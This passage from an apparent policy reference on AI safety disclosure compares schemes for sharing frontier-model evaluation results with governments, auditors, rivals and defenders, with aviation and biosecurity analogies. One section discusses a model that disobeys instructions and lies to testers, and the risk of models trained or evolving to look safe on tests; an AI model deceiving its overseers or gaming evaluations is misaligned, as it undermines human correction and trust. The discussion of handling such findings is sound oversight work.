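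Under the biology appendix, only the government would get evaluations of general biological skill, such as designing experiments or genetic sequences. The government, rival developers and outside experts would all get evaluations of biological risk, including whether the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. This split makes commercial sense because developers sell general skill in biology. But to prevent misuse, the risk evaluations should go to the smaller group, unless the wider group gets only the verdict and perhaps the score. The framework doesn't set that limit, and its list of documents for the risk category includes the code and data behind safety tests, which rivals could use to train their models.

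Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap considerably, and they don't define the boundary precisely. They give the example of an alignment method, which is both part of what a model can do and a way to make it safer. The Hugging Face attack is a more troubling example of the overlap. Under the framework, other developers would get a report of such an incident that left out the model's architecture, training methods and data. But a rival that wanted to prevent the same behaviour would need to know whether something in the training had encouraged it.

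They propose "differential disclosure", in which a developer gives different parts of the information to different recipients. For example, it might tell only some government agencies about a dangerous capability. This could solve most of the problems in the appendices, but somebody would have to judge each finding separately, and the three categories would do little to determine who receives it. For incidents, Shevlane and colleagues' exception for training methods that cause trouble would be a useful addition.

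Fear of lawsuits could keep companies from taking part, and a legal duty to disclose test results might discourage some from testing thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for what companies report and a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they participated in good faith.

### A coordinator who warns defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a system designed around the people who have to respond to a danger. A dual-use capability is one that can help with both attack and defence. A "finder" discovers the capability and reports it to a government office called the "coordinator", and "defenders" act on the report.

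One of the paper's two worked examples concerns a hacking ability that a developer finds before release. Suppose its testers discover that a model can break into the control systems of water plants. The report would then move roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends its evidence to the coordinator, which Congress would have designated. An independent researcher who found the same thing could use a reporting procedure that the developer had set up in advance.
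2. The coordinator decides whether the report is noteworthy. If so, it passes the report to a working group of defender agencies with a designated leader. For water plants, the group might include CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for the water sector.
3. The agencies work out which plants are exposed, and the developer helps them use the model to find the flaws first. It can also strengthen its safeguards, while the companies that supply its computing power tighten their security.
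4. The public hears about the capability after the defenders have had as much time as possible to prepare.

The coordinator needs people who can tell an important report from a trivial one. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts who repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, companies that fear being punished for not reporting might report everything, and the coordinator could miss an important report. The paper points to a similar problem at the CyberTipline, which receives American reports of online child abuse material.

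The paper suggests adapting Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method CISA uses for software flaws. Analysts answer a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and arrive at a decision such as "track" or "act". A version for AI could ask whether the model is already in use, whether attackers have something similar, and whether defenders can do anything about it.

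O'Brien and colleagues modelled their system loosely on the way security researchers disclose software vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after the maker repairs it. Researchers often set a deadline, such as 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore them.

This works well for a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, because the developer can repair the fault. It works less well for a dangerous capability:

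- A software flaw usually has one maker who can fix it. Thousands of separate operators may have to prepare for a model that can attack water plants.
- Some dangers have no repair. A health agency can stock vaccines and improve its monitoring, but it can't patch people against a new pathogen.
- A responsible finder can't threaten to publish instructions for a biological weapon, so a coordinator that sits on a report faces less pressure to act.
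- Other developers' models, including open-weight ones, may soon have the same capability.

Given the last difference, the coordinator's estimate of when attackers will have the capability anyway may be a better deadline than a fixed number of days. The coordinator could then plan the defenders' work back from that date.

A single coordinator could also become a bottleneck, or officials could order it to keep a report quiet. O'Brien and colleagues reply that their structure is a minimum and that people should remain free to share information in other ways. This answers the concern only if finders use those other ways, so it would be safer for them to routinely send a copy to a second recipient.

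The nearest American counterpart is the Treasury's clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409. It deals with particular software flaws rather than warnings that a model has learned to find such flaws, and it has no role in biology.

Defenders may also lack the capacity to act. The same order directs CISA to help state governments and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, potentially including frontier models. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order doesn't address whether those organisations have the staff to run such tools safely. A small water utility would probably benefit more from a repaired product and someone to install it than from a frontier model.

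### Auditors who publish conclusions

Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors see much more than anyone else outside the company. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power, records of its decisions and interviews with staff. The company could show the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise documents it couldn't share directly. The public would get the auditors' conclusions but not the evidence.

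This arrangement is useful only to the extent that readers can trust the conclusions, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence a reader should have in the result. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for all frontier developers.
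- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements, and they look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take even less on trust.
- **AAL-4** allows auditors to rule out any deception by the company that would significantly affect their findings.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible with the methods and institutions of the time. Auditors therefore could not yet rule out serious deception by a company. If an AAL-1 audit finds no serious problem, readers should conclude only that the auditors found none in what they could see.

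Stating an audit's level lets readers adjust their confidence in its conclusion. This is much better than presenting every audit as equally reliable, but people may remember that a company "passed" and forget the level. Developers should therefore have to give the level wherever they quote the conclusion.

The paper also proposes that conclusions expire. Each would list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if the company changed something important, such as the model or its safeguards. A developer then couldn't rely on an audit of a model that its customers no longer use. Automated monitoring could detect some of the changes that would cause a conclusion to lapse.

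Auditing needs more specialists than the field has now. The paper's scope includes misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Few organisations could cover all of this, so lead auditors could hire subcontractors or work in a consortium. The paper acknowledges that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and proposes accreditation and a body that supervises auditors to counter this.

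Even a perfect audit might not help a defender such as a hospital, which wouldn't get the full report and can't do much with a statement that a developer's safeguards meet a standard. This isn't really a flaw in the design, because audits are meant to justify trust. But an auditor who discovers a dangerous capability should have a duty to tell someone who can respond, such as the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose.

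### Federal research centres and trusted partners

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, proposes changing who checks models under Executive Order 14409. The NSA director has authority over both the standard for a "covered frontier model" and the decision on whether a model meets it. The federation warns that no qualified outsider could catch the agency's mistakes under this arrangement.

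One proposal would use Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, independent organisations that do specialised research for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres would assess models, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way through FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorise it.

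Under this plan, the assessors and the agencies would see the classified tests and the results, but the public would not. An extra assessor adds expense and delay. The federation replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. This reply is fairly convincing about the expense but less so about the delay, because the assessment would have to fit into a review of at most 30 days.

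The centres' independence is a bigger concern. They take no money from the developers they would assess, so they have little reason to please them, but they do depend on the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and one of its agencies, the NSA, sponsors a candidate, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres could probably catch a technical mistake, but they would struggle to resist political pressure. An evaluator with other sources of money would be a better check on that pressure.

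The federation's other recommendation concerns "trusted partners", the organisations that can use a covered model before its wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the agencies responsible for the classified benchmark also help choose these partners. Early access could give a partner a head start over its competitors.

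The government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A bank that is refused can't tell whether it failed a security check or officials preferred a competitor. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes some of its criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine records. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was also unclear by October who could see the framework and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

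The criteria for choosing partners should be public, even if a list of the partners could help thieves. The federation would have NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. They might cover companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software, for example. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* makes a similar suggestion for models. The tests could stay classified, but developers could use a public measure of computing power or capability to tell whether to expect a review.

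Even with published criteria, strict security requirements that protect the model could exclude the organisations most at risk. Meserole told a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026) that AI may make it worthwhile to attack small, poorly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Giving these operators an unreleased model would be risky, so it would be better to make their software suppliers trusted partners, who could then repair the products the operators use.

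### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get past safeguards; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities of concern, such as progress towards helping with weapons or cyber attacks.

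According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of such prompts, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. They have also used the arrangement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could have both harmless and harmful purposes. The Forum reports concrete improvements to members' safety and security but gives outsiders no figures or detailed cases to check this claim against.

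The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, all for safety or security. For example, a company can use a rival's finding to improve its filters, but not to plan a product. This restriction works better for a harmful prompt than for news about a rival's capabilities, because an executive can't forget that news when planning the next release.

The agreement also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers. The Forum planned in February 2026 to test sharing with other frontier companies, and it is exploring what it could share with governments. Meserole told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, and that strengthening these channels would be faster than building new institutions. He is probably right about speed, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed a coordinator partly because companies have reasons not to report, and stronger voluntary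 channels don't remove those reasons.

The Forum is also wary of mandatory reporting. It argues that voluntary sharing works better for near-misses, and that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. This is plausible, though the Forum's members would also benefit from having fewer duties. The Forum's stronger argument is that a duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond. This concern applies directly to coordinated disclosure.

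### How competition law limits sharing

Competing companies can break the law by agreeing to restrict output, and exchanging sensitive business information can also expose them to legal liability. Just Security reports that employees at leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries about competition law as a central reason for not collaborating more. US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on replacements in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

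The best official antitrust guidance is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the authorities considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They distinguished this kind of information from information about prices, output, customers, costs and business plans. The statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can coordinate on their models' capabilities or release dates.

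For evaluation results, this means that the layers least open to misuse can be the riskiest to share under competition law. A working attack is the most dangerous layer, but it closely resembles the technical information that the 2014 statement covers. A score from an unreleased model is much less useful to an attacker, but it reveals a coming product to competitors. The coarse reports that Shevlane and colleagues suggest for rivals would reduce this problem, provided they also left out release dates.

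Agreeing on how to respond to a result is legally riskier than sharing it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that if two developers saw an alarming score and agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat this as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing laws that protect joint research would help only partly. A proposal published in Lawfare calls for officials to say that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

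Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that this would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need an exemption for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The same article describes a Senate proposal that would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data.

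Companies probably don't need an exemption to share technical findings. The Forum's members have been sharing them without one, and a company that is unsure can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. New official guidance would still help cautious lawyers approve sharing. Amodei has a stronger case for changing the law to allow joint decisions to delay a model.

### What 2026 has tested

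None of the five arrangements says exactly which layers each recipient would get, so some entries here are interpretations.

| Arrangement | Government | Independent testers or experts | Other developers | Defenders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible reporting | All layers, plus details of training | Test results, incidents and safeguards | The same, if they also contribute | Results in their own field, if they are government agencies | Not a recipient |
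| Coordinated disclosure | Evidence of the capability | Mainly finders, not recipients | Help defenders, and may receive warnings | Noteworthy reports, with enough detail to respond | News of the capability, after defenders have had time |
| Frontier AI auditing | The full report in some cases | Almost everything, for the auditors | Published conclusions | Published conclusions | Conclusions and their assurance level |
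| Federal research centres | The assessment, and the final decision | The model and classified tests, for the chosen centres | Not a recipient of rivals' results | Early use of the model, for trusted partners | Criteria for partners, but no results |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing still being explored | Not yet a recipient | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Not yet a recipient | General guidance |

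Responsible reporting and coordinated disclosure both depend on a government body that can receive a bad result and respond to it. The White House silenced CAISI in 2026 and could do the same to a coordinator, which counts against relying on such a body, at least in the United States. The other routes that O'Brien and colleagues would leave open are therefore more important than they seemed in 2024.

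The evidence on defenders is more encouraging. When UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC had practical advice ready for British organisations. But that advice concerned a published test, so it doesn't show that a confidential warning would reach defenders through a coordinator before a model's release.

Developers have accepted deeper outside access sooner than one might have expected in January. METR's access at Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though METR hasn't yet published an assessment under the new terms. The White House accord may do less to raise standards, because its published terms require an external auditor but no particular assurance level, so an AAL-1 audit might be enough.

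Events have also strengthened the case for publishing partner criteria, but have made publication look less likely. Three weeks after the federation made its proposal, the government refused to release any part of the framework or its messages about trusted partners. Publication may therefore require a court order or a new law.

The proposals give the least guidance on disputes between governments. Kolt and colleagues discuss American and British agencies as possible recipients, but don't say what should happen if one government objects to another receiving a result. O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States alone. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, the developers had no agreed rule for handling the request. Allied governments could agree in advance on a rule that sets how long a review can delay an ally's access and which warnings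 must go out immediately.

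## How can one decide who gets a particular finding?

General schemes for sharing results don't settle every case. A developer that discovers its unreleased model can break into hospital networks still has to decide which agencies, evaluators and competitors to tell. It can decide more carefully by comparing the harm each extra recipient would prevent with the risk each extra copy of the finding would add.

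### A simple rule

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose some recipients already have a finding and the developer is considering one more. The new recipient is worth adding if:

V(S with r) − V(S) > pᵣ × Π(1 − pₛ) × H

S is the set of existing recipients, and r is the new one. V is the harm that a set of recipients would avert, so the left side is the extra harm averted by adding r. On the right, pᵣ is the chance that r leaks the finding, and H is the harm a leak would do. Π is the product of the existing recipients' chances of keeping the secret. The rule includes this product because a leak by r does extra harm only if nobody else has already leaked the finding.

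Suppose the finding is a working attack on hospital networks, and a leak would do 100 units of harm. A government agency can order hospitals to protect themselves but can't fully interpret the test records. An independent evaluator can interpret the records but has no power over hospitals. The agency alone would avert 12 units of harm and the evaluator alone would avert 6, but together they would avert 30, because the agency could act on the evaluator's interpretation. A rival developer could use the finding to improve its safeguards, but that would avert only 1 more unit.

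| New recipient | Chance of a leak | Extra harm averted | Extra leak risk | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, full copy | 0.02 | 12 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Yes |
| Evaluator, full copy | 0.03 | 30 − 12 = 18 | 0.03 × 0.98 × 100 = 2.94 | Yes |
| Rival developer, full copy | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 100 = 4.75 | No |
| Rival developer, summary only | 0.05 | 1 at most | 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 10 = 0.48 | Yes, if the summary is still useful |

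The last row assumes that a leaked summary would do only 10 units of harm. The summary is worth sending if it preserves at least half of the benefit to the rival.

O'Brien and colleagues quote a guide to software vulnerabilities that describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule assumes that leaks are independent, but the agency and the evaluator might store their copies with the same cloud company. This can make the second copy less risky. If the evaluator's copy always leaked whenever the agency's did, adding the evaluator would raise the chance of any leak from 2% to only 3%, so the expected loss would be 1 unit instead of 2.94. A second copy is riskier if it makes the first less safe. For example, staff may be more willing to leak when investigators would have more suspects. If that doubled the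 agency's chance of leaking to 4%, the expected loss from adding the evaluator would be 4.88 units, still far less than the 18 units gained.

The rule also applies to one finding at a time. A recipient with a hundred findings is a more attractive target than one with a single finding, so its chance of a leak should rise as its collection grows.

Recipients can also suppress a finding. If the agency has a 30% chance of doing nothing, the two recipients together would avert 22.8 units on average instead of 30, and the evaluator's contribution would fall from 18 to 14.4. The harm from misuse must be counted separately. An intelligence agency might use a software flaw for its own attacks instead of reporting it. If there were a 10% chance of misuse as harmful as a leak, the agency would cause 12 units of harm on average, as much as it could avert by itself.

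The probabilities are guesses, so it helps to ask how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. The evaluator is worth adding until its chance of a leak reaches about 18%, six times the original estimate, so it matters little whether the true figure is 2% or 4%. The decision about the rival is much less certain, because a full copy would be worth sending if the chance of a leak were below about 1%.

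Delay also makes a warning less useful. Suppose attackers will have the same ability in 20 weeks, and the value of a warning falls steadily until then. Each week of delay in telling the agency and the evaluator would reduce that value by 1.5 units, while the summary for the rival is worth at most 0.52 units after subtracting the leak risk, so a developer shouldn't hold up the main warning while its lawyers edit the summary.

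The answer can also change over time. Once hospitals have repaired the flaw, a leak might do only 10 units of harm, and the rival could then get the full copy. The developer should therefore reconsider its decision whenever the danger changes.

### A safeguard failure

Suppose an outside tester finds a prompt that makes a released model answer questions about weapons. The developer needs the prompt and the transcripts immediately, because only the developer can repair the model. The tester should keep a copy to check whether the repair works.

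The report also has to reach the right team. O'Brien and colleagues note that a safeguard failure can be hard to distinguish from a dangerous capability, since a prompt that defeats the safeguards may reveal an ability nobody knew the model had. Staff who handle ordinary security reports should be able to pass such a discovery to the people who assess dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer might block the prompt without investigating the ability.

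Other developers should get the prompt if it works on their models. The rival in the example gained only 1 unit, but a company with the same weakness might gain 8, which outweighs the 4.75-unit downside of sending a full copy. The tester can often check whether a rival has the weakness by trying the prompt on its public products. It's best to tell all the affected companies together and agree on a date for announcing the repair, because an early announcement by one company could help attackers break into the others' models.

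A government evaluator should get the verdict and a general description at the same time as the developer. It needs the prompt only if it will help test the repair. The public can wait until the repair is done, but should then learn what kind of safeguard failed and for how long.

The deadline for the first notice could be based on existing rules for cyber incidents. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 72-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure and a one-hour limit for US federal agencies. Seventy-two hours seems fair for a tester reporting to a developer, or a developer reporting to a government. The developer should also say how quickly it will answer, because a tester who hears nothing may publish the prompt.

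### A rise in biological capability

The second worked example in O'Brien and colleagues' paper is about an AI tool that designs viruses. With each new version, more of the designs seem likely to work. Academic researchers test the latest version before its release and find that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Many others may be able to build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

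The finding goes to a group of agencies led by the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services. Scientists at a military laboratory check it, and health officials work out which pathogens they should prepare for. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen orders by looking for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but the tool can design harmful proteins that don't resemble any of these. The companies therefore work with researchers on new screening methods, while the developer restricts who can use the tool.

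This is an invented scenario, so it isn't evidence that the agencies would respond well. But it does illustrate how differently recipients would use the same finding. For a real finding of this kind, the layers could go to:

- a government evaluator and cleared biologists, who would get the full records in a classified facility as soon as the developer confirms the result
- a health agency, which would get the verdict, the type of pathogen and an estimate of when others will have the same ability, but no laboratory steps
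- DNA synthesis companies, which would learn what kind of order their screening misses and could test new methods with the government's help
- independent biosecurity specialists, who would get the scores and test methods, and could see the transcripts if they worked in the classified facility
- other developers, which would learn only that the model had passed a threshold
- the public, which would get the verdict once defenders have had time to prepare.

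If the records contain a workable method for making a pathogen, a leak might do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100. Giving full copies to both the agency and the evaluator in the earlier example would then add 49.4 units of expected harm and avert only 30. Removing the laboratory steps might bring the harm from a leak back down to 100. It would then be worth including both recipients again, provided they could still avert most of the 30 units. Using a classified facility would also help by lowering the chance of a leak.

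O'Brien and colleagues warn that confirming a finding could itself be a crime, for example if a tester had to make a controlled substance to prove that a model's instructions worked. An independent evaluator may therefore need a government partner to stay within the law. Even a lawful experiment can create a dangerous sample, so specialists should review the instructions before anyone tests them.

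The developer should also report smaller improvements. Several experts O'Brien and colleagues consulted warned that small increases in ability can add up to a crisis without any single one causing alarm. Sending every new model's scores to a government evaluator would show the trend without disclosing instructions for causing harm.

### Deceptive behaviour in tests

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model sometimes disobeys its instructions and then lies about it. A criminal can't do much with this news, so a leak would usually do little harm to the public. It might do a lot of harm to the developer's reputation, but that shouldn't count in H, because then the most embarrassing findings would reach the fewest people.

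The main difficulty is finding a recipient that will act. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that no US agency was clearly responsible for deception or for models acting on their own. They suggest that their proposed coordinator track such risks until it finds an organization better suited to handle them. In the meantime, the developer is the most important defender, because it can restrict the model, retrain it or shut it down.

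The developer should get the transcripts immediately, since the model may already be in use inside the company. But the developer shouldn't get every test, because it could train the model to pass them. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even if developers merely avoided training methods that led to bad scores, the field could gradually favour methods that produce models good at appearing safe. The evaluator should therefore keep some tests private and use them on the retrained model.

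A government evaluator and a second independent evaluator should get the transcripts too, and enough access to run their own tests. If both see the behaviour in different settings, it is less likely to come from one badly designed test. They should start before the developer gives the model important internal work, even if the public release is months away.

Other developers should hear about the behaviour promptly, and about the training method if it seems to be the cause. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such reports to maintain a list of high-risk or banned training approaches. The list would be useful but would need strong evidence, because one deceptive model is rarely enough to show which part of its training was responsible, and a hasty ban could stop developers from using a harmless method.

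The public can get a summary fairly soon, including how often the model deceived its testers and what the developer did about it. The exact test scenarios should stay private, because future models might learn to recognise them from published descriptions.

### When the body with authority lacks expertise

Some bodies can order a company to act but can't interpret a difficult result. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports from AI developers, could be in roughly this position.

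The rule can give the wrong answer here if the developer considers recipients one at a time. Suppose the agency alone would avert only 1 unit of harm because it can't read the records, and the evaluator alone would avert only 1 because nobody has to listen to it. Their leak risks are 2 and 3, so neither seems worth telling. But if together they would still avert 30 units, at a combined risk of 4.94, the developer should tell both. So it should consider likely pairs as well as individuals.

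The developer could tell the authority anyway, pair the authority with experts, or bypass it and tell someone else. These options can be combined, and aviation has experience with all three.

### Aviation's expert go-between

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else.

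*Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, gives a more troubling account from Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system. She says United Airlines had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that some crews found the wording confusing, but the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". NASA's history doesn't mention this warning. If Connell is right, the FAA received the crucial information in time but didn't prevent the deaths.

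The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months. Pilots had good reason to avoid it, because the FAA could punish them for the mistakes they reported. According to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, the FAA asked NASA to run the system instead because NASA had no enforcement role.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976. Its analysts, many of them with experience in aviation, identify the hazard in each report and remove anything that would identify its sender. If the hazard needs attention, they alert a body with the authority to act on it. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. These bodies therefore receive a small number of warnings that experts have already checked.

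These figures don't show how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know. But the system did get people to report, which the FAA had been unable to do by itself.

An AI version could work similarly, with a non-regulatory body such as the US testing centre or UK AISI receiving reports and explaining the important ones to regulators. Hiding who sent a report would be harder than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that build frontier models. Kolt and colleagues also point out that a reader might identify the developer from the evaluations it ran. They would remove developers' names mainly from what rivals and outside experts receive, and let governments with good security see who sent each report.

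Informing a second authority can be useful when the first would have to reconsider its own decision. AOPA describes how pilots used the NASA system to report dangerous glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in California. The FAA had approved the plant, but the warnings also reached the California Energy Commission, and the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

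The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a regulator can miss when it is given a cut-down document. The aircraft had flight control software called MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically. Two crashes involving MCAS, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The FAA had full authority to approve or reject the Boeing 737 MAX. But according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, the agency did not know enough about MCAS, an automated flight control function, to independently assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. The project may have had too few FAA specialists, and some of the agency's engineers had limited experience with important technical aspects of the aircraft. MCAS became much more aggressive during development, but some certification documents still described the earlier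 version.

Someone also removed the information about MCAS from the draft pilot manual. As a result, the FAA board that judged what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system. The board had expertise in pilot training, but it couldn't ask about software left out of the manual.

Summaries of AI test results could leave recipients unaware that something is missing. A developer might have good reasons to remove a method for making a pathogen, but it should still note in every shortened version which parts were removed and who has the full copy. It should also update these versions when the model changes.

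The FAA had access to expertise through Boeing, whose employees performed many of the checks on its behalf. JATR did not object to such delegation in principle, since aviation authorities around the world use it. But the FAA needed enough specialists to supervise the work, and there were signs that Boeing's employees had faced undue pressure. A government that can't interpret an AI result should likewise be wary of relying on the developer to interpret it.

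In May 2019, after the second crash, the FAA announced that a Technical Advisory Board would review Boeing's software fix (Shepardson, 2019). The members came from the FAA, the US Air Force, NASA and the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, and none had taken part in certifying the aircraft. Kiefer, a board member, testified that this allowed the team to examine the changes objectively.

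The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the board was meant to inform the agency's decisions on whether to approve the new software and let the aircraft fly again. The FAA kept its legal authority, but it now had experts who could tell it whether Boeing's technical claims were sound. This is a good model for pairing an authority with experts, though some members worked for the FAA and so weren't independent of it.

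The FAA created the board only after 346 people had died. A government that expects to receive AI results should choose its experts before it needs them. It could keep evaluators under contract, with security clearances where necessary, and exclude anyone who had worked on the model in question. Excluding everyone who had ever worked with the developer would probably leave too few people.

Experts should also admit what they can't judge. JATR had no maintenance specialists, so it declined to say whether the training for maintenance staff was adequate and recommended a separate study. An AI evaluator that understands deception but not virology should do the same with a biological finding.

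Congress also tried to fix the lack of information with a law passed in 2020. Under that law, the FAA proposed a rule in 2024, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, that would require manufacturers to give the agency certain safety-critical information and keep it up to date. This would be useful, but the FAA would still need people who could understand what it received.

### Lessons from biology and software security

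Researchers in dual-use biology have found it difficult to share dangerous details with only some people. In 2011, a Dutch team and an American team altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board of outside experts recommended publishing the conclusions without the full methods and giving the methods separately to researchers and health officials who needed them.

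But there was no system for deciding who should get the details or for sending them. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 doubted that anyone could create one quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. The next month, the US board considered revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, unanimously for the American paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch one. Journals published both that year.

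The US government had consulted experts, and they still disagreed. An authority can't leave the whole decision to its advisers, because they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The case also suggests that developers and governments should agree on recipients, secure channels and legal permissions before a dangerous biological finding appears. Otherwise, they may have to choose between telling almost nobody and telling everyone.

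Software security has a better way to bypass a slow recipient. A researcher who can't get a company to respond can contact the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its analysts can help the company understand the flaw and can warn other companies that use the same code. They can't order the company to fix the flaw, but the centre normally publishes it 45 days after the first report, even if there is no fix.

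Nobody could safely set such a deadline for a method of making a pathogen. Anyone who bypasses the authority with that kind of finding should tell another body that can protect people, such as a health agency or an allied government.

### A sensible order

A developer should usually tell the authority immediately, even if the authority can't interpret the full result. A plain verdict and a clear request for action might avert only 1 unit of harm, but if a leak of the verdict would do 10 units, the expected harm from telling the authority is just 0.2 units. Shevlane and colleagues suggest using videos or interactive demonstrations to explain risks to policymakers. An official who struggles with a transcript may understand the danger after watching a model break into a simulated hospital network.

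The full records should go to a qualified evaluator at the same time, and the evaluator should brief the authority within days. This arrangement may also be cheaper than building a new expert office. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a coordinator with 15 staff would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, which is most of the US testing centre's total budget. A smaller agency could share evaluators with other agencies and pay them only when it needs their help. The authority should choose the evaluators, because a developer might choose ones likely to play down the problem.

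The developer should bypass the authority if it does nothing by an agreed date, or immediately if waiting would put people in serious danger. For the hospital attack, the developer could give the software's maintainer the details needed for a repair and ask a second agency to warn hospitals. The developer should tell the first authority what it has done, unless that authority is misusing the finding.
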